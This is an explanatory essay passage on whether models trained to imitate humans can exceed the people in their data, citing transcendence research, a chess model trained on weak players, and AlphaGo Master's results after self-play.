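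Research on transcendence contradicts this less directly than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues claim only that a model can remove errors, and they say they have no evidence of novel abstract reasoning. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three kinds of transcendence leave out what they call skill discovery.

But a model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. Suppose a chemist has published that a compound lowers the level of a certain protein, and a doctor has published that too much of this protein causes a disease. A possible treatment follows from the two papers, even if nobody has read both. A collection of 50,000 facts contains more than a billion pairs, and people have considered only a tiny fraction of them. A model that has learned all the facts could find useful combinations without running any experiments.

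There is some evidence that models do this, but it is limited. In the invented world of facts, the model had to write out the intermediate step to answer most of the questions that required two demonstrators' knowledge. Abreu and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which larger models did only slightly better. Those questions were easier than research because the right answer always followed from the two facts. The compound in the example might be toxic or might not reach the right part of the body, and someone would have to run a trial to find out.

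So an imitator can know more than any one person, and conclusions that follow from what people have written can be new to everybody. Silver and Sutton's argument is much stronger for questions that existing records don't settle. For example, the value of AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequence would have been very hard to work out from games in which nobody played it.

### Do imitators stay near human level?

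Some arguments in AI alignment, the field that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, rest on the assumption that a system trained to imitate humans will stay near human level. This is plausible for a pure imitator if "human level" means the level of the best people, but false if it means the level of the people in the training data, since a chess model trained on games by players rated below 1000 reached about 1500. A model that combines many specialists' knowledge may also have far broader knowledge than any person, even if it isn't better than the best specialist in any field.

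Zhang and colleagues expected that people worried about superintelligence might cite their paper as evidence of a threat, so they stressed how limited their claims were. Their caution fits their own experiments, but it offers little reassurance about systems that imitate first and practice afterward. AlphaGo Master first trained to predict human moves. After self-play, it won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals.
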